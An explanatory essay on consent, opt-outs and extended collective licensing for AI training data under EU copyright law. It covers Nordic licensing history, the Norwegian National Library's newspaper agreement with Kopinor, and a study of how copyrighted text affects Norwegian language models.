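# Collective consent and opt-outs for AI training data, and what they mean for provenance and accountability

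## Who decides whether a work may be used for AI training

Developers train AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, on enormous collections of text, images, music and computer code. Much of that material is in copyright, and developers never contacted most of its rightholders (the authors, publishers and others who own the copyright or a related right). Lawmakers can forbid the use until each rightholder agrees, allow it until a rightholder objects, allow it in return for payment, or allow it unconditionally. A less familiar option is extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries introduced for broadcast music in the early 1960s. A society that already represents many rightholders negotiates a licence, and the law extends that licence to similar works by people who never joined, who can then withdraw their works.

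All of these rules need a default for owners who do nothing, whether because they don't know about the use, don't mind it, or can't work out whom to write to. That default determines what happens to their works.

### How a training set comes together

A developer usually starts collecting training data with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch and store web pages, typically by following links from one page to the next. Search engines also use crawlers, and some chatbots use them to look up answers when a user asks a question. A website can list in a file called robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages, but each crawler's operator chooses whether to obey.

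Developers also download collections that others have built. Commercial products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion draw on datasets that LAION, a German non-profit, makes for machine-learning research (Quintais, 2025, *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*). Developers buy access too, and a British Film Institute study counted more than 79 licensing deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog.

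The developer then filters the data, removing menus, adverts, duplicates and spam, and splits what is left into small units that a model can process. During training, computers load these units in batches and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions (of the next word, for instance) slightly better. By then the developer has probably copied an ordinary news article several times: on download, on cleaning, and in memory during training. Each step can lose the article's web address, its author's name and any notice attached to it unless someone takes care to keep them.

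### Why copying engages copyright

EU law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works, "temporary or permanent", "in whole or in part", but nobody needs a copyright licence to read a book.

The word "temporary" matters a good deal here because a computer cannot display or play a work without making a short-lived copy in its memory, so a rule that counts such copies treats plain digital reading as copying. The Lund University lawyer Axhamn (2025) traces the word's history in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*. At a diplomatic conference in 1996, the European Communities wanted the author's right to cover temporary copies and the United States did not. The delegates took a vote, which is very rare at such conferences, but still left the point unclear. In 2001 the EU settled it for its own territory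 by adopting the broad definition, which includes temporary copies, and then exempted the transient copies that web browsing and network caching produce. Axhamn thinks the exemption probably does not help AI developers, because it covers only copies whose sole purpose is a transmission between third parties or a lawful use of the work.

Most European legal opinion holds that training an AI model involves copying covered by copyright law, though some lawyers still disagree. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar concluded that using protected works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction. As an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, he proposes a ruling before the judges decide. Whether the finished model also contains copies is a separate question. In a case that the German music society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court found that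 copyright can be infringed when a model memorises and repeats training text.

Consent under copyright law is separate from consent to the use of personal data. The copyright in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer and not the sitter, who has to rely on privacy and data-protection law for any control over how the portrait is used. A licence from the photographer therefore doesn't give a developer the sitter's consent. The default rules for training data deal only with copyright.

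### Why developers do not ask everyone

If copying needs permission, asking each owner individually costs more than the licence is worth for most works. If a training set holds a hundred million separately owned items, and a clerk needs ten minutes to find each owner and send a letter, the task would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Wolters Kluwer notes that the revenue attributable to any single work in a vast dataset is likely to be very small. So for most works the deal never happens, even where both sides would have been content with it.

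This argument is weaker for big catalogues. A newspaper group or a record company owns thousands or millions of works and has lawyers, and the 79 deals show that developers do negotiate with such owners. Bilateral contracts leave out the many individual authors who each own only a few works. Wolters Kluwer adds that only well-funded developers can afford such contracts.

Copyright has long dealt with large numbers of small rightholders through collective management organisations (CMOs), societies that license works on their members' behalf. Members authorise a CMO to negotiate with users, collect and distribute the fees, and pursue people who use the works without a licence. In the EU, CMOs operate under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014). A few have begun to sell AI licences, including the Swedish music society STIM, which announced one in September 2025.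 But an ordinary collective licence covers only members' works, and a 2025 questionnaire of the EU Council, which Wolters Kluwer quotes, found that CMO licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

An extended collective licence also covers, by law, rightholders who are not members of the collective organisation. Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the EU's main recent copyright statute, lets member states adopt such licences, but only in defined areas where obtaining individual permission is "typically onerous and impractical", and with safeguards for non-members.

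### What EU law permits, and on what condition

The same directive already sets a different default for AI training. Article 4 requires every member state to allow the copying of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and correlations. Anyone, including companies, may rely on Article 4 without paying the owner, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

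The third paragraph limits the exception to works whose use "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as its example of an appropriate manner. Once a rightholder has reserved the use, the exception no longer applies, and a developer must obtain authorisation before training on the work, according to *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. National courts have disagreed about what form a valid reservation must take, and the question is still in dispute.

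A reservation does not prevent copying under Article 3, a parallel exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions. In September 2024 a Hamburg court accepted LAION as a research organisation in a suit by a photographer whose picture it had copied. A research dataset can therefore lawfully include a picture even if its owner has expressly objected. A commercial developer who later copies that dataset needs a separate legal basis. Article 4 would require the developer to respect the reservation if it is still attached to the picture.

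It is unclear whether the drafters of Article 4 had generative AI in mind. The European Commission's original 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. The Council and the Parliament added Article 4 during negotiations, and Axhamn complains that this makes its intended scope hard to determine. Authors' organisations seem to have been taken by surprise. According to Axhamn, almost no category of authors had reserved its rights by the June 2021 deadline for national implementation.

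Quintais calls it mostly settled that training a generative model counts as text and data mining (TDM), though a few scholars disagree. Advocate General Szpunar has now backed that view. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises that the TDM exception generally permits free use of protected works for training language models. His opinion of 3 November 2026 does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and he described his views on training as partly provisional.

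The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, also places duties on developers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model to have a policy to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technology where needed. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The Commission's AI Office was due to start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Quintais identifies a gap in these duties, which apply to model providers and so don't cover an organisation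 that only builds datasets, as LAION mostly does.

All of this is likely to change. The Commission has been consulting on copyright and AI. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports the consultation's deadline, which fell on the same day as Szpunar's opinion.

### Five default rules

The EU's opt-out rule is one of five that lawmakers have adopted or proposed. Under an opt-in rule, nobody may use a work until its rightholder agrees. A statutory licence permits the use in return for payment, and the rightholder cannot refuse. A levy has a similar result, but the money comes from a charge on a product or service, as it does for private copying in some European countries. Under free use, developers need neither permission nor payment. Japan's copyright act seems largely to allow this, and Israel's justice ministry has interpreted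 Israeli law the same way. In the United States, it depends on how courts apply the doctrine of fair use.

| Default rule | If the owner does nothing | Can the owner refuse? | Who gets paid? | Who must keep records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Nobody may train on the work | Yes, by not agreeing | The owner, on whatever terms the two sides agree | The developer, who needs proof of each permission |
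| Extended collective licence | Licensed developers may train on it | Yes, by withdrawal | Members and non-members, through the CMO | The CMO (members, withdrawals, payments) and the developer (works used) |
| Exception with reservation | Anyone with lawful access may train on it | Yes, by reservation | Nobody, unless the owner reserves and then sells a licence | The developer, who must find and respect reservations |
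| Statutory licence or levy | Developers may train on it against payment | No | Rightholders, through a collecting body | The collecting body, and the developer if payment depends on use |
| Free use | Anyone may train on it | No, short of keeping the work out of reach | Nobody | Nobody, as far as copyright goes |

The entries on records describe what each rule needs in order to work, which is sometimes more than statutes require. Article 4, for example, does not require anyone to keep a log. In the EU, the documentation duties come from the AI Act, and they would apply to model providers whichever of the five rules governed the copying.

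Of the schemes in the table, the EU exception lets owners refuse the use of their work but doesn't pay them if they allow it, while a statutory licence pays them without letting them refuse. Owners who reserve their rights under the EU exception can still sell a licence, so Wolters Kluwer slightly overstates the problem when it describes the exception as a binary choice between exclusion and uncompensated use. The description is about right, though, for a single author who has no one to negotiate with.

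Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, treats the choice as a simple trade-off in which easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He favours the EU's opt-out as a compromise between opt-in and unrestricted use. The trade-off holds well enough across those three options, but it is less obvious for the two paid defaults, under which developers could access nearly everything and owners would still receive something. The dispute over those defaults is about the price and whether the money reaches the right people.

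### Reservation and withdrawal

"Opt-out" can refer to two acts with different consequences. Axhamn uses it for both a rightholder's exit from Article 4 and a non-member's exit from a Nordic extended licence.

Suppose a novelist who belongs to no CMO has put some stories on her website. Under Article 4, if she does nothing, any developer may copy them without paying her. She can prevent this by making a *reservation*, which means attaching a machine-readable notice to the stories that applies to every developer. She loses no income by doing so, because developers did not have to pay her for copying.

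Now suppose her country has an extended collective licence for AI training. If she does nothing, developers who hold the licence may copy her stories, and she is owed a share of the fee. She can stop this by making a *withdrawal*, which means telling the CMO to take her works out. She then loses her share but regains the right to bargain for herself. Article 12 guarantees that she can withdraw "at any time". Article 4 has no such wording, and a developer who copied her stories before she posted the notice will argue that the exception covered those copies.

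A reservation and an extended licence can also apply to the same work. A developer has little reason to pay for works that Article 4 already lets it copy for free, so an extended licence becomes valuable mainly once many owners have reserved their rights. Axhamn argues that if rightholders do this on a large scale, demand for their works will remain, and a CMO could supply the missing consent. But the novelist may have reserved her rights because she wanted no AI training on her stories at any price, and an extended licence could then permit it anyway. Article 12 does not make a notice on a website count as a withdrawal from the licence, so unless national law does, she has to object twice, in two places.

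### Provenance and audit

A novelist who reserves her stories from AI training needs a way to find out whether developers complied. Data provenance is the record of where each item of training data came from, on what terms, and what the developer did to it afterwards. An audit is a check of a particular claim about a model or its data by someone with a reason to doubt the developer's word. An auditor might want to know whether the developer copied the novelist's stories after she reserved them, or whether questions from a benchmark test leaked into the training set and inflated the model's score. The auditor can look up the answer if the provenance is good, but otherwise has to infer it from how the model behaves.

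The AI Act requires less detailed records than this. Axhamn notes that the public summary does not list individual works. The technical documentation goes to the authorities on request, not to authors.

Szpunar's opinion came in a case that Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Like Company alleged that Google had used its articles to train the underlying models and that the chatbot had reproduced them in its answers. Szpunar was willing to presume that the chatbot had used the articles in answering, but he found nothing to support the training allegation. He advised the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, partly for that reason and partly because the press publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, and he does not regard training as such a use.

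## How extended collective licensing works and the case for it

Extended collective licensing began as a way to legalise Nordic broadcasters' unlicensed use of music. Around 1960, the public stations had agreements with their national music societies, but these covered only the societies' members. Identifying non-members would have cost too much, so the stations played the music without checking. According to Axhamn, the societies tolerated this and even promised to cover any damages that a non-member might claim. But every unlicensed broadcast was still an infringement, and the broadcasters risked criminal penalties.

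The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence, under which composers would have had to allow the broadcasts in return for payment. The rightholders' organisations and the committee preparing the legislation both rejected this because they thought it took too much away from the owner's exclusive right and favoured broadcasters over other users. They also held that the broadcasters had the resources to find non-members. That argument is hard to reconcile with what the legislators then adopted, which spared the broadcasters that search.

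The broadcasters' second proposal won over both the rightholders and the legislators. The Swedish professor Svante Bergström had coined the name for it, the extended collective licence. A broadcaster that had an agreement with a representative society could now also play similar published works by non-members, who had a right to payment and a right to object. Bergstrøm (2026), in *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses*, traces the idea partly to Nordic labour law, with its collective agreements between employers' organisations and unions. (This Bergstrøm works at the National Library of Norway and is not the professor.)

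In 1980 Sweden extended the model to photocopying in schools, where nobody could tell which pages teachers had copied. Schools paid a lump sum based on rough statistics from a few institutions, and the society decided internally how to divide it. Legislators therefore required the society to treat non-members like members when dividing the money. They also entitled non-members to individual payment if they could prove how much of their work a school had used, and provided for mediation when negotiations stalled. AI training resembles photocopying more than radio in this respect, because a station knows which songs it played, while even a developer with a perfect list of its training data couldn't say how much each article had contributed to the model.

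Denmark in 2008 and Sweden in 2013 went further and adopted general provisions, which let a collecting society and a user define a new area of use themselves. The European Commission's *Report on the use of collective licensing mechanisms with an extended effect* (2021) counted 14 member states with an extended licence or a similar mechanism, most commonly for broadcasting.

### From mandate to payment

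An extended licence begins as an ordinary collective licence. Authors and publishers give a CMO a mandate, a contract that authorises it to license particular uses of their works. According to Bergstrøm, a large number of the rightholders concerned must have directly authorised the specific use that the CMO wants to license, so a CMO can't use photocopying mandates to license AI training. CMOs also sign agreements with their counterparts abroad to represent foreign authors.

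The society then negotiates with the user, in this case an AI developer. Neither has to reach a deal, but the EU's 2014 directive on collective management requires them to negotiate in good faith and give each other the information they need. The society must charge fees that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use, and it must disclose the criteria behind them, though not the full calculation. If it declines to offer a licence, it must give reasons.

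In Denmark, Finland and Norway, the state must also approve the society. The regulator checks whether the society represents enough of its field and can manage the rights properly, and may later withdraw its approval. *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training*, by the Swedish practitioners Hillerström, Ghenbari Lundberg and Grettve von Rosen, describes Sweden's system as having no approval procedure, but the European Commission reports that Swedish societies receive authorisation for five years at a time.

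Once there is an agreement, copyright law extends it to works of the same kind by people who never gave the society a mandate. The developer can then use those works without facing claims from unknown owners. The society has to publicise the licence before it starts. According to Axhamn, the Swedish government thinks general information on the society's website should normally be enough. But an author who has never heard of the society has little reason to visit its website, which is one ground for doubting that silence amounts to consent.

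A non-member who wants to withdraw usually writes to the society. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, a message to the user also works, whereas Hungary requires a formal signed statement. Some countries allow withdrawal only for whole categories of works. The European Commission found that in most countries a withdrawal took effect at the end of the calendar year, because users find it easier to have a licence for a full year. Most of the national laws it described predated Article 12 of the 2019 directive, and a wait of up to twelve months is hard to reconcile with that article's right to withdraw at any time. The delay matters more for AI than it did for radio, where a station can simply stop playing a song, because leaving a work out of the next training run doesn't change a model already trained on it.

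The last step is payment. The society usually looks for non-members itself, using specialised databases, online searches and contacts with other societies. Some non-members come forward on their own, but the European Commission found few such claims. The developer must give the society any information it has that is needed to divide the money, which may include a list of the works it used. In the Nordic countries, non-members can also demand individual payment if they can show that someone used their works. For AI training, they could hardly show this unless the developer disclosed what it had copied.

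### What Article 12 requires

After a 2016 judgment on out-of-print French books cast doubt on national schemes, Sweden and some other member states proposed Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019).

The article allows extended licensing only in areas where getting individual permission is onerous and impractical. This protects existing markets, since a collecting society should not take over where owners already sell licences one by one. Wolters Kluwer thinks the training of generative AI meets this condition well. That seems right for freelance articles and short stories, but a licence for a narrower class of works would be easier to defend than one for "all text", which would also cover the newspaper groups that have been signing contracts with developers.

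The society must also be "sufficiently representative" of the owners of that type of work, and of the rights it is licensing. This protects non-members, who have no say in the negotiations, because people in much the same position have agreed to the terms. Bergstrøm argues that terms a representative group would accept voluntarily will often be acceptable to the rest. National laws require a "substantial", "numerous" or "significant" membership, and Bergstrøm notes that even in Sweden and Finland, where the term is "majority", the test has not meant an actual majority.

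Representativeness may be the hardest condition to meet for much of the web. In its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, Meta said that developers could never locate the owners of internet reviews and other casual writing. An extended licence removes the need to find every owner in advance, but it requires a collecting society that many such owners have joined, and people who post restaurant reviews don't generally join one.

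Equal treatment means a society cannot license non-members' works and keep the proceeds for its members. It also applies to the terms of the licence. The European Commission considers that failing to pay non-members would infringe copyright.

Article 12 also says that non-members must be able to withdraw "easily and effectively" at any time. Denmark, Finland and Norway had guaranteed this right only under some provisions and otherwise left it to the agreement. According to Bergstrøm, critics of a general right to withdraw argued that it could let one contributor block the use of a work with many owners, and that individual payment already met the same concerns. Denmark changed its law because of the directive, and Norway has proposed to do the same. The publicity requirement supports the right to withdraw because non-members need to know about a licence before they can withdraw from it.

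### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 40,000 writers who own 1.6 million short works. All of them have reserved their rights under the TDM exception, so developers can't copy the works for free. A CMO represents 24,000 of these writers. It agrees with one developer on a fee of €4 per work for a year and keeps 10 per cent for its costs, which leaves €3.60 per work. Of the 16,000 non-members, 500 withdraw. They own an average of 200 works each, far more than the others, because prolific owners have the most to gain from separate deals.

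| | Members | Non-members who stay | Non-members who withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 24,000 | 15,500 | 500 |
| Works they own | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Works in the licence | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Total payment | €4,320,000 | €1,080,000 | €0 |
| Average per writer | €180 | about €70 | €0, but free to sell their own licence |

An ordinary collective licence would have covered 75 per cent of the works, and the extension raises this to about 94 per cent. The developer pays €6 million and signs one contract. A writer with 20 stories in the licence receives €72, whether or not she is a member.

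She receives it only if the society finds her, though. If it traces 60 per cent of the non-members and their works are evenly spread, €432,000 stays unclaimed. Nordic societies have long spent part of their income on collective purposes such as stipends, and EU law allows them, within limits, to use money they can't distribute for social, cultural and educational activities. Money owed to an untraced novelist may therefore fund a colleague's stipend.

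Tracing people also costs money. If the society spends €50 to find and pay each non-member, reaching all 15,500 would cost €775,000, most of what it owes them. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, has argued that creators would get very little from collective licences for AI and that the administering societies would take most of the money, according to Stephens's summary in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. Whether she is right depends mainly on the fee per work and the cost of finding each owner. The worst case is a low fee spread over many owners with few works each, which is also the situation the extended licence is meant for.

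The effect of withdrawals also depends on the form of the fee. If the developer had paid a lump sum of €6 million, the 500 withdrawals would have raised everyone else's payment from about €3.38 to €3.60 a work, and the developer would have received fewer works for the same money. A lump sum is plausible, since in 2024 the National Library of Norway and the Norwegian society Kopinor moved their agreement on digitised books from a rate per page to a lump sum.

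### The case for using it for AI

Axhamn expects a shortage of permissions once many owners have reserved their rights, and compares several ways of dealing with it. Lawmakers could abolish the right to reserve and add a levy, or impose a compulsory licence, but either way owners could no longer refuse. An extended licence would also give developers broad access, while keeping a negotiated price and the owners' right to withdraw. Axhamn therefore considers it closer to ordinary collective management than to a compulsory licence, and thinks it could strike a "fair" balance.

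Developers would mainly gain legal certainty. A broad licence protects them from claims by owners they never knew about, and the European Commission reports that some societies also indemnify users against claims from people who have withdrawn.

Without extended collective licensing, authors with only a few works may earn nothing from AI training. Hillerström and colleagues describe the choice in practice as often "extended collective license or no license". A society with a broad repertoire can also negotiate a higher fee than a single author could. The Swedish legislators of 1980 expected negotiation to bring in more than a compulsory licence normally would, but they were considering photocopying, and AI developers may bargain harder than schools.

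Six Nordic societies that license text and images argued for collective licensing in June 2025, in a joint statement on Kopinor's *Tre prinsipper for KI* (2025). They ask developers to disclose their training data, get permission and pay fairly, including for past unauthorised use. They argue that collective licences can offer broad repertoires and legal certainty on a scale that individual contracts can't match, while authors and publishers stay free to license directly. They defend collective licensing in general and do not mention extended collective licensing. Their support is to be expected, since they would earn money from such licences, but their argument about scale still holds.

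American rightholders are more divided. The U.S. Copyright Office found more support for extended licensing than for compulsory licensing, particularly among visual artists' organisations, but many owners wanted only voluntary deals. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, proposed an extended licence to collect compensation for past training, with authors who withdrew keeping their right to sue. For future training, the licence would cover works that people don't usually sell, and only the organisations best placed to reach professional writers would represent them. The Office considered legislation premature but, according to MediaPost, would look at extended licensing where voluntary deals are unlikely to fill the gaps.

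Rightholders in the Nordic countries have rarely withdrawn from extended licences, which offers some encouragement, but a composer who is happy to be on the radio may feel differently about training a machine to write songs. Hillerström and colleagues list high levels of withdrawal among the problems specific to AI and ask whether the model would still work. They also stress the order in which the Nordic system developed: "First came the organisations, then the agreements, and after that the regulation." A country that starts with the regulation may have nobody to run the licence, and Axhamn concedes that a lack of established, reliable societies could be a structural obstacle elsewhere.

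### Structural objections

Article 12 lets a country extend a licence only for use on its own territory, but large developers gather data and train models in many places. A Danish extension does not cover copies made in Ireland or Virginia. Wolters Kluwer warns of a patchwork of national licences that would cancel out the savings extended licensing is supposed to bring.

Societies can get around this to some extent by working together. The National Library of Sweden wanted to give 40 researchers at a Finnish university access to Swedish television broadcasts, so it signed agreements with one society in each country. The societies agreed to represent each other, and each relied on its own country's law to cover non-members. The library has a similar pilot for books in Malawi. These projects are tiny, and the approach only works if every country involved has a suitable law and society. The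 EU could instead give national licences effect across borders, as it already does for cultural institutions using works that are no longer on sale. In 2021 the European Commission said it was too early to consider this for other uses because the directive had only just entered into force. It also noted that the safeguards are hard to apply across borders, partly because it would be hard to judge whether a society is representative at EU level.

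For now, the territorial objection is close to decisive for a company that trains in several countries. It matters much less for a national library that trains a model in its own language on its own computers, and Norway has already concluded an extended licence for this kind of project. The objection could still apply to such a library if the finished model contains copies of works, because distributing the model abroad might then also require foreign rights.

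Competition lawyers worry about licensing societies' market power. The European Commission found that in practice only one society per field can usually grant extended licences, which it said risked excessive fees. The Swedish broadcasters Kanal 5 and TV4 took the music society STIM to court over its tariffs, alleging abuse of a dominant position. The 2014 directive largely codifies the case law from such disputes. Societies must use objective, non-discriminatory criteria and charge reasonable fees, but Axhamn notes that they don't have to grant a licence.

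Wolters Kluwer thinks that societies selling voluntary licences lack bargaining power against the largest AI companies, and an extended licence would reduce that imbalance somewhat. Start-ups have more reason than these companies to worry about the price. The U.S. Copyright Office suggests that fees based on a share of revenue or profits, without a large payment up front, might suit smaller developers.

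Developers could also pay twice for the same works. Suppose a company has bought a newspaper group's archive directly, and the society's extended licence covers the same articles. Bergstrøm notes that an individual licence can override an extended one, and the newspaper group can also withdraw. If the society charges per work, it can leave those articles off the bill, but if it charges a lump sum, the developer has to negotiate a discount. Either way, both sides need to know which works each contract covers, so this objection is about record-keeping and seems the easiest to meet.

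The objection about memorised output is harder to answer. A licence to copy works for training does not cover a chatbot's answer that repeats one of them almost word for word. That answer may infringe copyright separately, as the Munich court's decision against OpenAI suggests, and Wolters Kluwer notes that removing duplicates from the training data and filtering can't fully prevent such answers. The TDM exception leaves the same gap. Hillerström and colleagues see an opportunity here, because the two sides can negotiate a licence that also covers outputs.

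Wolters Kluwer replies that a licence this broad could interfere disproportionately with owners' exclusive rights, since the outputs might compete with the originals. Article 12 also requires a society to be representative for each right it licenses, so it would need mandates for outputs as well as for training, and an author who accepts training may well object to a chatbot that reproduces her stories. More authors might accept a narrower clause that covers only accidental repetition by a developer that uses agreed filters. Without a clause on outputs, a licensed developer could train lawfully but could still face a claim whenever its model repeated a work.

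## Extended collective licensing applied to AI in Norway, Denmark and Spain

On 19 December 2025, the National Library of Norway and Kopinor signed a contract that lets the library train language models on the country's newspapers. The Norwegian state pays NOK 45 million (roughly €4 million) a year. The government had asked the library to build models that write good Norwegian and Sámi, and wanted other public bodies and companies to be able to use them. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which represents newspaper publishers, negotiated the terms. Kopinor signed on behalf of its 23 member organisations, which include unions of journalists, novelists, translators and photographers.

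### What the library may copy, and from whom

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* covers only the text of press publications. It excludes photographs, illustrations, sound and video, as well as magazines, weeklies and the specialist press. The library chooses which of the remaining publications to use. It may train general models on them and later adjust those models for quality and bias, but it may not build a specialised model that could deliver a news service.

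Recent news is also excluded, because new articles are worth the most to publishers. The contract's wording is awkward ("up to one year from the date of publication"), and the National Library of Norway reads it as excluding articles published less than a year before it releases each model. The cutoff is currently the end of 2024, according to Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, an article in the Norwegian trade magazine Journalisten.

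The contract covers non-members only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office has approved Kopinor as a representative organisation "within the scope of this agreement". Applicants can submit authorisations from rightholders as evidence that they are representative, according to the government's business portal Altinn. It is unclear whether the office has given this approval. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), describes the society in general terms as approved for extended licensing, which doesn't settle whether the approval covers AI training.

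Without the approval, the contract is an ordinary collective licence that covers only members. The two parties evidently saw this risk. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover the agreed use, Kopinor and the library will each pay half of any claims from outside rightholders. Otherwise Kopinor covers such claims in full, as long as the library has paid and kept to the terms. The library therefore gets much of the legal certainty that developers hope for from an extended licence, but part of it comes from Kopinor's promise to pay rather than from the statute.

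### Leaving the agreement

A rightholder may withdraw works from the agreement before or after it enters into force. The contract calls this a reservation. A withdrawal affects only future training. If a newspaper withdraws in March, the library must leave its articles out of the next model but may keep distributing the model it released in February. Ending the whole contract also does not affect models that the library has already trained and shared.

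A separate procedure lets rightholders list individual articles that the library must remove because of data protection, defamation, copyright infringement or any other reason they consider relevant. They update the list every three months, and the library then deletes the listed articles from its training corpus. The library must also keep a record of its deletions and show it to rightholders who ask.

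Two other clauses make withdrawal less attractive to a publisher. The licence for the finished models bans services that replace access to the newspapers, but publishers covered by the agreement are exempt from the ban unless they have withdrawn. A newspaper group that wants to build its own news assistant on a Norwegian model therefore has a commercial reason to stay in the agreement.

The library also requires the remaining corpus to be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If withdrawals change that, it can ask to renegotiate the contract, including the fee, or terminate it immediately. In the simplest kind of lump-sum licence, each withdrawal leaves more money for everyone else, but here a large number of withdrawals could leave less, or nothing. These terms protect the library from paying NOK 45 million for a corpus reduced to a few local papers, but one big publisher's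 decision to withdraw can also affect the income of everyone who stayed.

### Who gets the money

Publishers keep half of the NOK 45 million, and the other half goes to people who write for the newspapers. Greger reports that the money is divided among newspapers in the library's corpus after deductions for freelancers and the news agency NTB. Journalists at each newspaper then share their part equally, whether or not they belong to the union. Photographers and video journalists get nothing because the models are trained only on text. Aftenposten, one of the largest newspapers, was due about NOK 450,000. A typical payment would be NOK 2,000 to 4,000, but some journalists on small local papers could receive close to NOK 10,000 because they have fewer colleagues to share with.

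The payment does not depend on how many of a journalist's articles the library used. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the Norwegian Union of Journalists, told Greger that dividing the money more individually would have required dedicated staff, and that it made no sense to spend millions from the pot on administration. The contract requires the library to give Kopinor information about the dataset's contents so that Kopinor can distribute the money, but leaves the details to a later agreement. Because the shares are equal, Kopinor needs to know little more than which newspapers the library used.

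A rough calculation supports Tryggestad. An earlier research corpus at the library contained 46.8 million newspaper documents. If the licensed corpus is about the same size, the fee comes to about one krone per document a year, or less than ten euro cents. Identifying the author of an old, unsigned news item could easily cost more than that.

Kopinor's operating costs were 10.4 per cent of its income in 2025, which is some evidence against the fear that collecting societies would absorb most of the money from AI licences. That figure covers all of Kopinor's business, mostly copying in schools and universities, and excludes whatever its member organisations and MBL spend on passing the money on. When Kopinor can't find or pay an individual who is owed money, the claim lapses after three years and Kopinor divides the sum among its member organisations.

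### The licence for the finished models

Kopinor's agreement does not let the National Library of Norway give its training corpus to companies, which must get permission from the rightholders themselves. But the library may give away the models it has trained, and its *NB-License* (2026) lets anyone use, modify and sell them without paying.

The library adapted this licence from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, and added some restrictions. Users must not intentionally recreate material from the training data. They also need a separate agreement with the owners to offer the public a service whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or otherwise replace the licensed newspapers. Anyone who passes on the model must pass on these restrictions, which also apply to any new model trained to imitate it. The library says the restrictions mean the licence doesn't meet the usual definition of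 open source.

The library has promised Kopinor that it will watch for breaches, send warnings and end the licences of users who ignore them. It can do this for a public website that summarises Aftenposten's articles, but it is much less likely to notice a breach by a company that runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers.

The licence also makes the user responsible for the model's output, including any memorised text. It forbids deliberate copying of the training data, but a model can repeat an article without being asked to. The library gives no warranty that the output is free of infringement. Kopinor's promise to cover outside claims protects the library but not a start-up that has built a chatbot on the library's model.

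The contract also doesn't cover all of a model's training data. The library usually builds on existing models, and under one clause the agreement does not affect any training that a base model has already undergone. In May 2026, the National Library of Norway (2026) announced Borealis, a family of models built on Google's Gemma 3. Google chose the training data for Gemma, and Kopinor had no say in it. In August the library planned to launch a set of models trained on copyrighted newspaper text in both their main training and their fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. A newspaper can know that the Norwegian part of the training was licensed without knowing whether the foreign base model was also trained on its articles.

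### The experiment behind the agreement

The government was willing to pay partly because of a research project called Mímir. In 2023 the government asked the library to find out whether copyrighted text improved Norwegian models, and to suggest how to pay for that text. The library worked with two universities, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

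The researchers built two collections of text. The "base" collection had about 40 billion words and excluded copyrighted material, except for some newspapers already available for language technology. The "extended" collection had about 82 billion words. It added 18 billion words of books, 9 billion words of newspapers, and more foreign-language text to keep the proportions of the languages the same.

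They then trained four main models with 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a model). Two started from scratch, one on each collection. The other two started from Mistral 7B, an existing model by the French company Mistral. All four trained for the same number of steps and on the same amount of text per step, so the models with the extended collection did not get a longer education. The researchers tested them on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills, and ranked the models on each skill:

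| Skill (1 = best) | Base, from scratch | Extended, from scratch | Base, from Mistral | Extended, from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
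| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Among the models trained from scratch, the one with copyrighted text ranked higher on all nine skills. That advantage mostly disappeared among the models that started from Mistral, where the one trained on the extended collection ranked higher on four skills, lower on three and level on two. The paper's text and its ranking table differ on which of these models ranked higher on fairness and on Norwegian language, but the tally is the same either way. The ranks don't show how large the differences were.

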